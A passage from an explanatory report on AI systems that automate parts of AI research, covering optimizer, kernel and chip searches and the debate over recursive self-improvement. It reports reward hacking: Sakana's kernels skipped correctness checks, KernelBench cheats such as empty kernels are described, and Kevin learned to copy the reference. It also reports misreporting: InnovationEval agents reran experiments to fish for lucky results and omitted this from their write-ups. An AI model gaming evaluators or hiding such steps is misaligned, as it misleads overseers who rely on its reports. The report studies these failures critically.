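Lion's designers reported that it could cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five, and that Google used it in a model for search advertising. Later tests on language models were less favourable. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Jean Kaddour and colleagues gave Lion and a standard optimizer the same compute budget. Lion's gains disappeared when the standard optimizer's step size shrank fully by the end of the run, as is normal practice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, compared ten carefully tuned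 optimizers. On models with 1.2 billion weights, even the best were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the fastest were human designs such as Muon and Soap. A new optimizer can therefore look much better than it is when the baseline is poorly tuned.

Searches have since moved on to algorithms for reinforcement learning. A common one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. In 300 rounds, Xu and colleagues found ten variants that beat GRPO on a small model. Three of them still brought statistically significant improvements in every subject tested on a model with 14 billion weights. The best variant raised the score on one competition, AIME 2024, from 20.0% to 31.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain is three and a half more correct answers. On OlympiadBench, a much larger set of problems, the gain was 5 points.

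Part of one successful variant is less new than it looks. It compares each answer with every other answer in its group of G and gives answer i the credit

Aᵢ = [1/(G − 1)] Σ tanh(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where r is an answer's score, the sum runs over the other answers j, and tanh is a function that limits large differences. Suppose that right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and k answers are right. A right answer then gets tanh(1) · (G − k)/(G − 1), and a wrong one gets −tanh(1) · k/(G − 1). Simply subtracting the group's average would give (G − k)/G and −k/G, which are the same numbers up to a constant factor. GRPO does subtract the average, but it then also divides by the spread of the scores. For right-or-wrong questions, any gain must therefore come from dropping that division or from the variant's other changes, such as randomly ignoring some of the most influential tokens.

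### Training code and research methods

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small example of a search over training code. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Karpathy reported that in two days the agent found about 20 useful changes to code he had already tuned by hand. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

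The gains on Anthropic's training-code task are far larger, rising from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. But the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, since a skilled researcher can make it 4 times as fast within a working day. The result is good evidence that Claude has become better at this kind of work, though not that Anthropic's own training runs, which its engineers have already tuned, could become 52 times as fast.

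Agents can also run the experiments that lead to a better model. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that works for days or weeks, proposing changes to advertising models, launching training runs and fixing failures, while people oversee the main decisions. Meta says that in its first production rollout, the agent doubled average accuracy over the baseline across six models and increased engineering output fivefold. These figures are hard to compare with other results because Meta chose both the baseline and the measure.

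Results from small experiments may also fail to carry over fully to production, as happened when Anthropic had Claude agents work on supervising stronger models.

### Chips

AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips, is the most disputed result in the field. A chip contains large blocks, such as memories, whose positions affect the length of the wires and therefore the chip's speed and power use. AlphaChip places these blocks one at a time and learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

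R = −(wire length) − λ(congestion) − γ(density),

where λ and γ set the importance of crowded wiring and crowded components. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts, who could need months.

Critics argue that Google compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's public code and tested it on open chip designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random moves and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs, often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at the software company Synopsys, reviewed the evidence and concluded that AlphaChip performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

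Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. AlphaChip is supposed to be pre-trained on other chip blocks, but the team started from scratch on every design. The team also used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too early. This is a serious objection, because a method that learns from earlier designs will do badly without that training. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until September 2024, so the team could not have tested one in 2023.

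Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chip, the TPU. The company says AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of the Trillium generation, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in the human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that the method is useful to Google. But it does not show whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because the comparison is with human experts and outsiders cannot test other methods on Google's designs.

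AlphaEvolve has also contributed a smaller change to the TPU by removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. This change is easier to verify because engineers can check that the circuit still gives the right answers. Novikov and colleagues report that Google added it to an upcoming chip after verification, but they do not say how much it improves speed or reduces power use.

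Gupta and colleagues' search for rules that manage a processor's fast memory shows how much the baseline affects the gain. The search ran for 18 days on SPEC 2006, a standard set of programs that researchers have used for years in competitions between such rules, and beat the best human rule by 0.9%. On programs from Google's data centres, where people had done less work on such rules, it beat the best earlier rule by 5.3% in two days. The human rule that had been best on SPEC 2006 was 9.5% slower on Google's programs than simply dropping whatever the processor had gone longest without using.

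Both gains come from simulations of general-purpose processors. For the Google programs, the final test ran the same 11 workloads as the search, but for longer, so the rule may do less well on other programs. People still had to check that engineers could build it in hardware.

### Production use and independent checks

A component in production has passed tests that a benchmark may leave out, such as those for reliability and compatibility with other software. But the company that uses the component normally reports the gain itself. Benchmark results are easier for others to check, though they may not carry over to real use.

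| Component | Reported gain | Where it applies | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling (AlphaEvolve) | 0.7% of computing resources | Production | Google |
| Gemini training kernel (AlphaEvolve) | 1% less training time | Production | Google |
| Advertising model (KernelEvolve) | Over 60% more work per second | Production | Meta |
| Chip layout (AlphaChip) | 6.2% shorter wires | Production | Google; outside tests of the method disagree |
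| Optimizer (Lion) | Up to 5 times less compute | Production and benchmarks | Google; later tests on language models found little or no gain |
| Kernels (CompoundingKernel) | 4.40 times as fast | Benchmark | The benchmark's site |
| Attention architecture (ASI-Evolve) | 0.97 points | Benchmark | The system's developers |
| Memory rule (ArchAgent) | 5.3% faster | Simulator | The system's developers |

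Outside groups have had more success reproducing the search methods than checking the production gains. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. Xu and colleagues list several systems from different teams that reached nearly the same best score on the circle-packing puzzle. These results make it unlikely that AlphaEvolve's success on such problems depends on something only Google has. But none of these teams can check how much computing power Google recovered.

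Stricter tests can also reverse a result. Qu and colleagues cite a re-examination of KernelBench, an earlier kernel benchmark, in which the best model's code fell from 1.43 times the baseline's speed to 0.88 times.

Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders see work inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish. The companies have little reason to announce failed searches, so the published successes probably overstate what a typical search achieves. They also have reason to keep their most valuable components secret, so the largest gains may be unpublished.

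## What must people still specify, and what goes wrong when they do it badly?

Every search in the last section worked within a specification that people had written, so those people deserve some of the credit for the results and some of the blame when a search goes wrong. Researchers can estimate how much by replacing only the search method or one part of the specification.

### The allowed designs

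Replacing a search method with random choice is a simple way to find out what the method contributes. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random from the same set that the architecture search method DARTS had searched, using about as much computing as DARTS had.

One of their two tasks was to design a small network that predicts the next word in a standard collection of English text. Each design had eight steps. Every step took its input from one earlier point in the network and applied one of four simple functions. The first step had one possible input, the second had two, and so on up to eight, so the number of possible designs was

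8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion.

The score was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random choice, 8 designs | 59.4 |
| Random choice, over 300 designs, with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random choice with weight sharing | 55.5 (56.5 in a repeat) |
| DARTS | 55.7 (55.9 in a repeat) |
| Design by hand | 54.4 |

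The first row is the comparison from the original DARTS paper. It made DARTS look far better than random choice, largely because it included only eight random designs. Random choice with weight sharing did about as well as DARTS, and its two runs differed by more than the gap between the two methods. The hand-made design beat them all, although it used a richer output layer that would probably have helped the others too.

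How can 300 tries be enough among 2.6 billion designs? If a search draws n designs at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the best fraction q is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance of finding at least one of the best 1% of designs is 8% with 8 random draws and 95% with 300, no matter how many designs there are. Random choice therefore works well whenever the top 1% are nearly as good as the very best. People had made this true by fixing the number of steps, the four functions and the rest of the network, which ruled out most of the bad designs before the search began.

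Language models have made the search methods much stronger, but a similar result has turned up. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares evolutionary coding agents with two simpler alternatives. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other also shows the model some randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully. On equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. Changing the set of allowed programs improved the best results, which simple and complex methods were about equally good at finding.

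*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes part of this. It points out that the plain alternatives did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, in any of the areas tested, and it finds them worse in the three areas it examines. But its own competitive method is also simpler than evolutionary search. The two papers therefore disagree about which simple method to use, and neither gives much support to the more elaborate evolutionary systems.

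In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined where the searches' gains came from. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four evolutionary systems and five language models on 16 mathematical and programming-contest problems. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. In a sample of 200 edits that a person also labeled independently, the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits.

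The most common type of edit was adjusting a number. Changes to a program's structure were less common, though their odds of raising the score were about 1.55 times as high. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier from an ancestor of the same program. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, froze their structure and tuned only the numbers. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings, and allowed just 24 tests per program. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the end of the run, 13 equalled or beat the evolutionary search's best score. In one case the search finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

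This means that an inexpensive, older tool could have replaced much of the later work on these problems, though not the language model's early structural changes, which the programs from the middle of a run already contained. This also makes scores hard to compare, because two systems can find equally good structures and still score differently if one program has more useful numbers to adjust.

Part of the result also comes from the starting program. When Gupta and colleagues searched for rules to manage a processor's fast memory, they first tried simple starting rules. The simulations were too slow for that, so they gave the system the source code of the best human-designed rule instead. The 0.9% gain on the standard programs therefore came on top of the years of human work behind that rule.

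### The evaluator

A search keeps any program that scores well, even if it doesn't do the intended task. This is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines as improving an easily measured proxy for the goal while performance on the goal itself stays the same or gets worse.

The formula for random choice also shows why large searches are so prone to exploiting flaws in the evaluator. If one proposal in 1,000 exploits a flaw, the chance that a search finds at least one is 10% after 100 proposals, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. An evolutionary search then makes the problem worse by using the false winner as a parent for later proposals. Retesting removes much of the luck from a noisy score, but it doesn't help here because the flawed evaluator gives the same wrong answer every time.

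The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then evolved faster versions. In February 2025 Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user found that some of the kernels exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let them avoid the correctness check. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups, and the company publicly acknowledged the exploit.

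Sakana's kernels were for problems from KernelBench, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways to cheat on that benchmark. One very simple way is to submit a kernel that does nothing. The evaluator reads the kernel's output from memory that can still hold the reference program's correct answer, so the empty kernel appears to be both correct and extremely fast. Other submissions call PyTorch's existing routines, or include a real kernel that the program never runs.

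People corrected the problem at several points. The Stanford lab made its tests more robust and published a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) documents kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter evaluator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed Sakana's archive of roughly 30,000 kernels for cheating before comparing its own kernels with them. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If that kernel exploited a flaw or merely called PyTorch, it was rejected and the next fastest was checked.

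That sort of review works after a search but comes too late if the score also trains the model. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. The model could earn a reward by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Each false reward makes the model more likely to copy again, so the developers had to build strict checks into the training.

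Some flaws are harder to spot than a kernel that does nothing. The simulator that Gupta and colleagues used can't handle data that skips the processor's last level of fast memory on its way to main memory. A check stops the program if this happens, but the compiler removes that check from the fast version of the simulator, which the search needed. One rule that the system produced sent data along this route, and the simulator dropped the data without counting the time needed to write it.

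This rule appeared to beat the best human rule by 3% in one setup and 4% in another. The best valid rule the system found beat the human rule by 0.7% and 0.9%, so the false gains were over four times as large as the real ones. A real processor that lost data in this way would be useless. The simulator had worked well enough for human researchers because they were trying to design a working processor, while the search optimized only the score.

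People also have to enforce limits that the evaluator doesn't measure. The instructions in this search limited each rule to 48 kilobytes of storage, but the language models sometimes ignored such instructions. The researchers could automatically reject programs with too many lines of code, but they could not easily tell from the simulator code how much storage a rule would need in hardware, so they checked the final candidates by hand.

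### Tests that cover too little

An evaluator without bugs can still mislead, because it tests only a sample of the situations that matter. A search can overfit by finding a design that does well on the sample but worse elsewhere. The attention architecture in the last section may be an example, since it lost most of its lead on the held-back tests.

Programming contests make overfitting easy to measure. Competitors see their scores on public tests while they work, and the organisers rank the final programs on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from 30 run-problem pairs on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

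The people who set the goal have to decide how general the component needs to be. The usual remedy for overfitting is to hold some tests back, but people sometimes want a close fit to one workload. Gupta and colleagues identified 13 settings in their winning rule that a chip could change while in use, and had the system tune them separately for each test program. This raised performance by about another 1.5% on average. The tuned settings may be poor general choices, but that doesn't matter if the chip can load the right ones for each program.

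### New ideas and research judgement

In all these searches, people had already found a problem worth solving and turned it into a score. Two studies from 2026 left more of that work to AI agents.

The first is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to find a new method of post-training (further training for a model that has already learned from text) that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access.

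Sol did best, with 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains Sol had obtained improperly, 15% remained. Even that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by luck. The agents acknowledged this in their notes. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

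The models also had trouble carrying out a known idea well. While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

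The second study had no target score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the data it was designed for. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing resources for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

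The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with logistical matters, such as a bug in the agent software. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but problems began when experiments failed. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tested six approaches on small or artificial examples, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

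Criticism did not redirect the agents either. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later raised. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

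An AI reviewer that can tell good research from bad would be very valuable as the evaluator in a search over research projects. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewer rejected two bad papers, but they can't say whether it can tell the difference, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both.

The two studies reached different findings about the agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. In a repeat of the data-detection project, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, whereas in InnovationEval it left its repeated runs out of the write-up. Having a target score may have encouraged it to focus on raising that score, but one run of each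 kind isn't enough to be sure.

Both studies are small. InnovationEval has so far used one human invention. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The team discloses that some of its leading members were already sceptical about imminent recursive self-improvement. It also says that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Unless Epoch had an unrestricted version, Fable 5's result in InnovationEval may understate what the underlying model can do.

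### How quickly the limits are moving

These results describe models from the middle of 2026, and earlier limits have not lasted long. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say the latest models score far better than models would have a year earlier, although their summary gives no scores for older models. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiments. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed all but one of the errors they hit. The collaborators were right, though, to expect the agents to take shortcuts in the research itself.

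OpenAI's own reports are consistent with this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol, after a brief prompt, chose the training settings and processors for a smaller model and ran the post-training. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's internal test of self-improvement. Choosing settings and running a training script is valuable, but it is the kind of engineering that agents already did well in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. An OpenAI employee later qualified the account, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model doesn't mention this.

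More computing improves judgement less than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues got better papers when they let the model reason longer before each step, but the same failures remained. In its repeat of the project, Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea at a larger scale. After the pilot runs, the researchers also asked Fable 5 to improve the agent software. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

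Progress is getting harder to measure because the tests can be gamed, like the evaluators in a component search. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

How much these limits slow AI development depends on how much of the work needs open-ended judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. A company that can turn most of its research into problems with a reliable score could automate much of it with agents like these. If progress depends more on new methods such as SDPO, people would still have to supply most of the ideas and decide which failures are worth retrying.

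## How does this differ from rapid recursive self-improvement?

A component search stops once it has improved one part of an AI system, while in rapid recursive self-improvement each system would quickly build a successor that is better at building the next one. People often picture recursive self-improvement as a machine that rewrites its own code. Drexler argued in 2019 that AI progress could accelerate just as much without such a machine, so its absence is no reason to expect slow progress.

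### Improvement spread across many tasks

Drexler starts from how people already develop AI. One group designs a training algorithm, another writes a benchmark and a third lays out a chip. Each task uses results from the others, but none requires competence at everything. Drexler argues that if AI can take over any of these tasks, in the limit it can take over all of them.

AI technology as a whole could improve recursively even if no single program modifies itself. For example, a better chip could speed up the search for a better optimizer, the optimizer could train a better code-writing model, and that model could help design the next chip. Each program can stay fixed until developers replace it with a new version.

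Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an early example. Gradient descent needs formulas for how each weight affects the error, and researchers used to derive these by hand for every new kind of network. Theano and later programs automated the work. According to Drexler, this automation helped start the deep learning revolution, along with large datasets and graphics processors. Theano removed a delay that had held back the field, although it had no goals and did not improve itself.

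A second part of the argument is that an agent able to rewrite itself into a superintelligence would first have to be very good at AI development. Its developers would already have weaker versions and know how to use them, so they could apply the same skill to ordinary research before anyone had built the agent. Doing all AI research inside one autonomous program would not make the work any simpler.

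This is a good argument that self-modifying agents are unnecessary, but people may build them anyway. Drexler says they offer "no compelling value", because customers want services, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and a system that can develop any new service on request could supply all of these. Yet he expects people to build such agents unless someone prevents it, partly because many researchers have long wanted to and automated AI development would make it easier. His argument about value also has little bearing on a person who wants power over others rather than services.

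### Fast research, slower applications

Drexler thinks such a process would need less human oversight in basic research than in applications. Basic research produces algorithms, architectures, training methods and research tools, which feed back into more research. Applications act in the world, for example by driving cars or caring for patients. The recursive loop is in basic research, which Drexler thinks could run fast with little oversight because its products do not affect the world directly. Applications need much more human guidance because developing them includes finding out what people want.

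Drexler also distinguishes three roles that people can play in research. They can participate by doing steps of the work, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for danger and step in if necessary. He argues that only participation necessarily slows the loop, because guidance and monitoring can happen outside it.

In a hypothetical example, an automated search takes seven days, and a person then spends one day checking the result before the next search starts, so a full cycle takes eight days. If the search becomes ten times as fast, the cycle takes 1.7 days, which is only 4.7 times as fast. If the next search starts without waiting for the check, the cycle takes 0.7 days, but the reviewer can check only 70% of the results. The developer then has to hire more reviewers or accept less scrutiny by checking only a sample or letting a program do some of the checking.

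Less scrutiny can do harm even in basic research. For instance, an automatic evaluator accepted Sakana's false kernel speed-ups, and the flaw went unnoticed until an outsider found it.

The boundary between research and applications has also become less clear since 2019. NVIDIA's attention search used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model that people use for many other purposes. Making such a model better at research also changes an application. Drexler's division works well for a kernel, which only has to produce the right numbers quickly, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

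### The self-modifying agent

Drexler was arguing against a picture of AI development that he associates with Good and Bostrom, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had done much to develop. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky contrasted an AI that redesigns its own ways of thinking with a person who acquires a better tool. The tool leaves the person's brain unchanged, but the AI improves the system that will make the next improvement.

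Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a "seed AI" that depends at first on its programmers. At a point he called the crossover, the system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than people's work does. Bostrom thought the rise to superintelligence might then take minutes, hours or days, although he also considered much slower rises. He argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to improve itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal.

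The table compares the two pictures on five dimensions. They differ on the first four, but either process could be very fast.

| | Automated R&D (Drexler) | Self-modifying agent (Yudkowsky and Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Many separate models, tools and chips | The agent's own design |
| Who sets the goal? | People, for each task | The agent, in pursuit of a final goal that people may have specified badly |
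| Who adopts the result? | Developers, after tests | The agent |
| Does the improver improve? | Yes, but as a collection of tools | Yes, as a single system |
| How fast is it? | Possibly very fast | Possibly very fast |

NVIDIA's search fits the first column on the first three dimensions. It changed one kernel, people set the goal, and people would decide whether to use the result in a product. It fits neither column on the fourth dimension, because the model that wrote the kernels did not change during the week.

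These dimensions are largely independent. For example, a process can be fast without an agent. According to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Bayesian optimization and related statistical methods for choosing training settings often need only about a tenth as much computing as grid search, which tries every combination of settings on a list. These methods have no goal beyond the score they optimize and no plans that outlast the search.

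Self-modification can also be slow. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine which alters its own instructions has a mechanism for learning, "but this of course does not get us very far". The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the remark appears on the project page of one of the recent experiments. A program that rewrites itself still has to test whether each change helps. If the tests take a week, it can complete only about fifty rounds a year.

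Human control depends most on who sets the goal and who adopts the result. Thousands of separate tools that approve one another's changes could be as hard to control as one agent that approves its own. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu similarly distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change, systems in which people audit the outcomes of an automatic test, and closed loops, which generate, test and apply changes without human review. Closed loops are rare in the research they cover. They consider these loops most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better".

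### Would competition favour agents?

Drexler's picture depends on developers choosing to keep people in charge of goals and adoption. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push them to give up that control. The essay's central distinction, between tools and agents, comes from GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and shows it to a person, while an agent carries out the action itself. A program that suggests a driving route is a tool, and one that drives the car is an agent.

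Gwern's first argument is economic. Waiting for human approval limits how much the whole process can speed up. In high-frequency trading, if a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed. People may eventually also make the results worse. When chess players first teamed up with programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

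Drexler partly answered this. He agrees that speed favours AI control in tactical decisions such as trading or missile defence, but he argues that in strategic decisions more is at stake and speed matters less. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person could choose among them quickly. But this choice is valuable only if the person can tell which option is better, and the history of chess suggests that people can lose this ability while keeping the formal authority to decide.

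The comparison with chess fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A kernel search has a clear result, as a chess game does, so there may soon be little reason for a person to choose its next step. Open-ended research is different for now. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising questions too early, and a good supervisor could have redirected them. The economic pressure in open-ended research will grow if the agents' judgement improves.

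Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better than tools. A learner that can choose its own data needs much less of it. Take the simple task of finding the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the labels change from "no" to "yes". A learner that receives labels at random points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the change to within ε, which means about 1,000 labels for an error of 0.001. A learner that can choose its points asks about the middle of the remaining interval each time and halves it with every answer. It needs about

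log₂(1/ε) = log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 labels.

Gwern lists many other choices that can improve a neural network, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which training settings to use. The list also includes network design, with Zoph and Le's architecture search as one example. Gwern then gives a general proof that an agent with enough data to learn when action helps should do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose to just give an answer.

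These points are convincing about the value of choice within a task, but they bear much less on open-ended goals. Gwern counts Zoph and Le's search as agency, but it also fits Drexler's idea of a service, because it had a defined task and a limited budget. Drexler's model includes agents for particular tasks. He objects only to the claim that progress requires a self-transforming agent with open-ended goals.

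The general proof also compares only performance. A developer has to pay for the extra training an agent needs to learn to make choices, as Gwern acknowledges, and has to check what the agent might do with its extra options. An agent that performs slightly better than a tool may still be the worse purchase if its mistakes are more expensive.

Later events have partly supported each side. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, the kind of passive learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. Drexler argued in 2023 that these models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. But developers then trained the models further by trial and error and put them inside agent software. NVIDIA's agent worked for a week without human intervention, as one would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

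### Can separate services match one general system?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that specialised AI services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single system could do everything, but he doubted that they would stay ahead. He thought powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

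One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A system might well have parts, but people would have to define what each part does and how the parts communicate. Ngo pointed out that networks trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed separately.

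He also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that can learn new tasks quickly. That system would look much like the general AI that Drexler considered unnecessary.

Ngo was largely right on this point. Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened his claim that a general agent would be much more complicated to build, and by then he thought people would probably build one. He still saw no need for such an agent, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow job through further training and instructions.

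Ngo's other main objection concerns the system that combines the services. Somebody or something has to decide which services to use, in what order and for what purpose. An AI that does this well would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods, so it might be dangerous even if every service under it were harmless. Companies would also have reason to remove the people above it. Ngo asks why a company would keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company might end up with one AI system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this outcome would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

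In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler replies that coordinating tools is just another task, and that a collection of tools can be general even if no single tool is. This shows that the coordinator need not be a superintelligence that can do everything. But Ngo's worry remains, because a coordinator with a narrow skill can still control a great deal. Drexler also rejects the idea that today's many tools will inevitably merge into one agent. He thinks efforts to prevent this are probably adequate, but does not explain why.

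Experiments so far have not shown a clear advantage for unified agents in AI research. The unified agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran whole projects but failed at the parts that required an overall view. The successful component searches were given tasks that people had already separated from the rest. This supports Ngo's claim that research judgement is hard to divide into services, but it also shows that giving the whole project to one agent does not supply that judgement.

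### Testing whether the improver has improved

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems that change their own code or weights, or those of another model. Their developers often describe these systems as steps towards recursive self-improvement. Separating a system's quality from its ability to make improvements makes that claim easier to judge.

Let G(I, x) be the gain that an improver I achieves when it starts from system x with a fixed budget. If I₀ is the old improver and I₁ the new one, the new one is better if

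G(I₁, x) > G(I₀, x)

for the same x. A rising score is not enough to show this, because an unchanged improver can also raise a score many times in a row. Shrinking gains don't rule it out either. For example, an old improver might raise a program's score from 50 to 60, after which a new one raises it from 60 to 66. The gain has fallen from 10 points to 6. But if the old improver could have raised the score only from 60 to 63, the new one is twice as good on this measure.

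### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

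The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and the software around it. The agent proposes and writes a change to its own software, and the new version is then tested on a set of programming tasks. An archive keeps earlier versions, any of which can become the parent of a new one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real bugs in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. The language model and the rules for choosing parents did not change.

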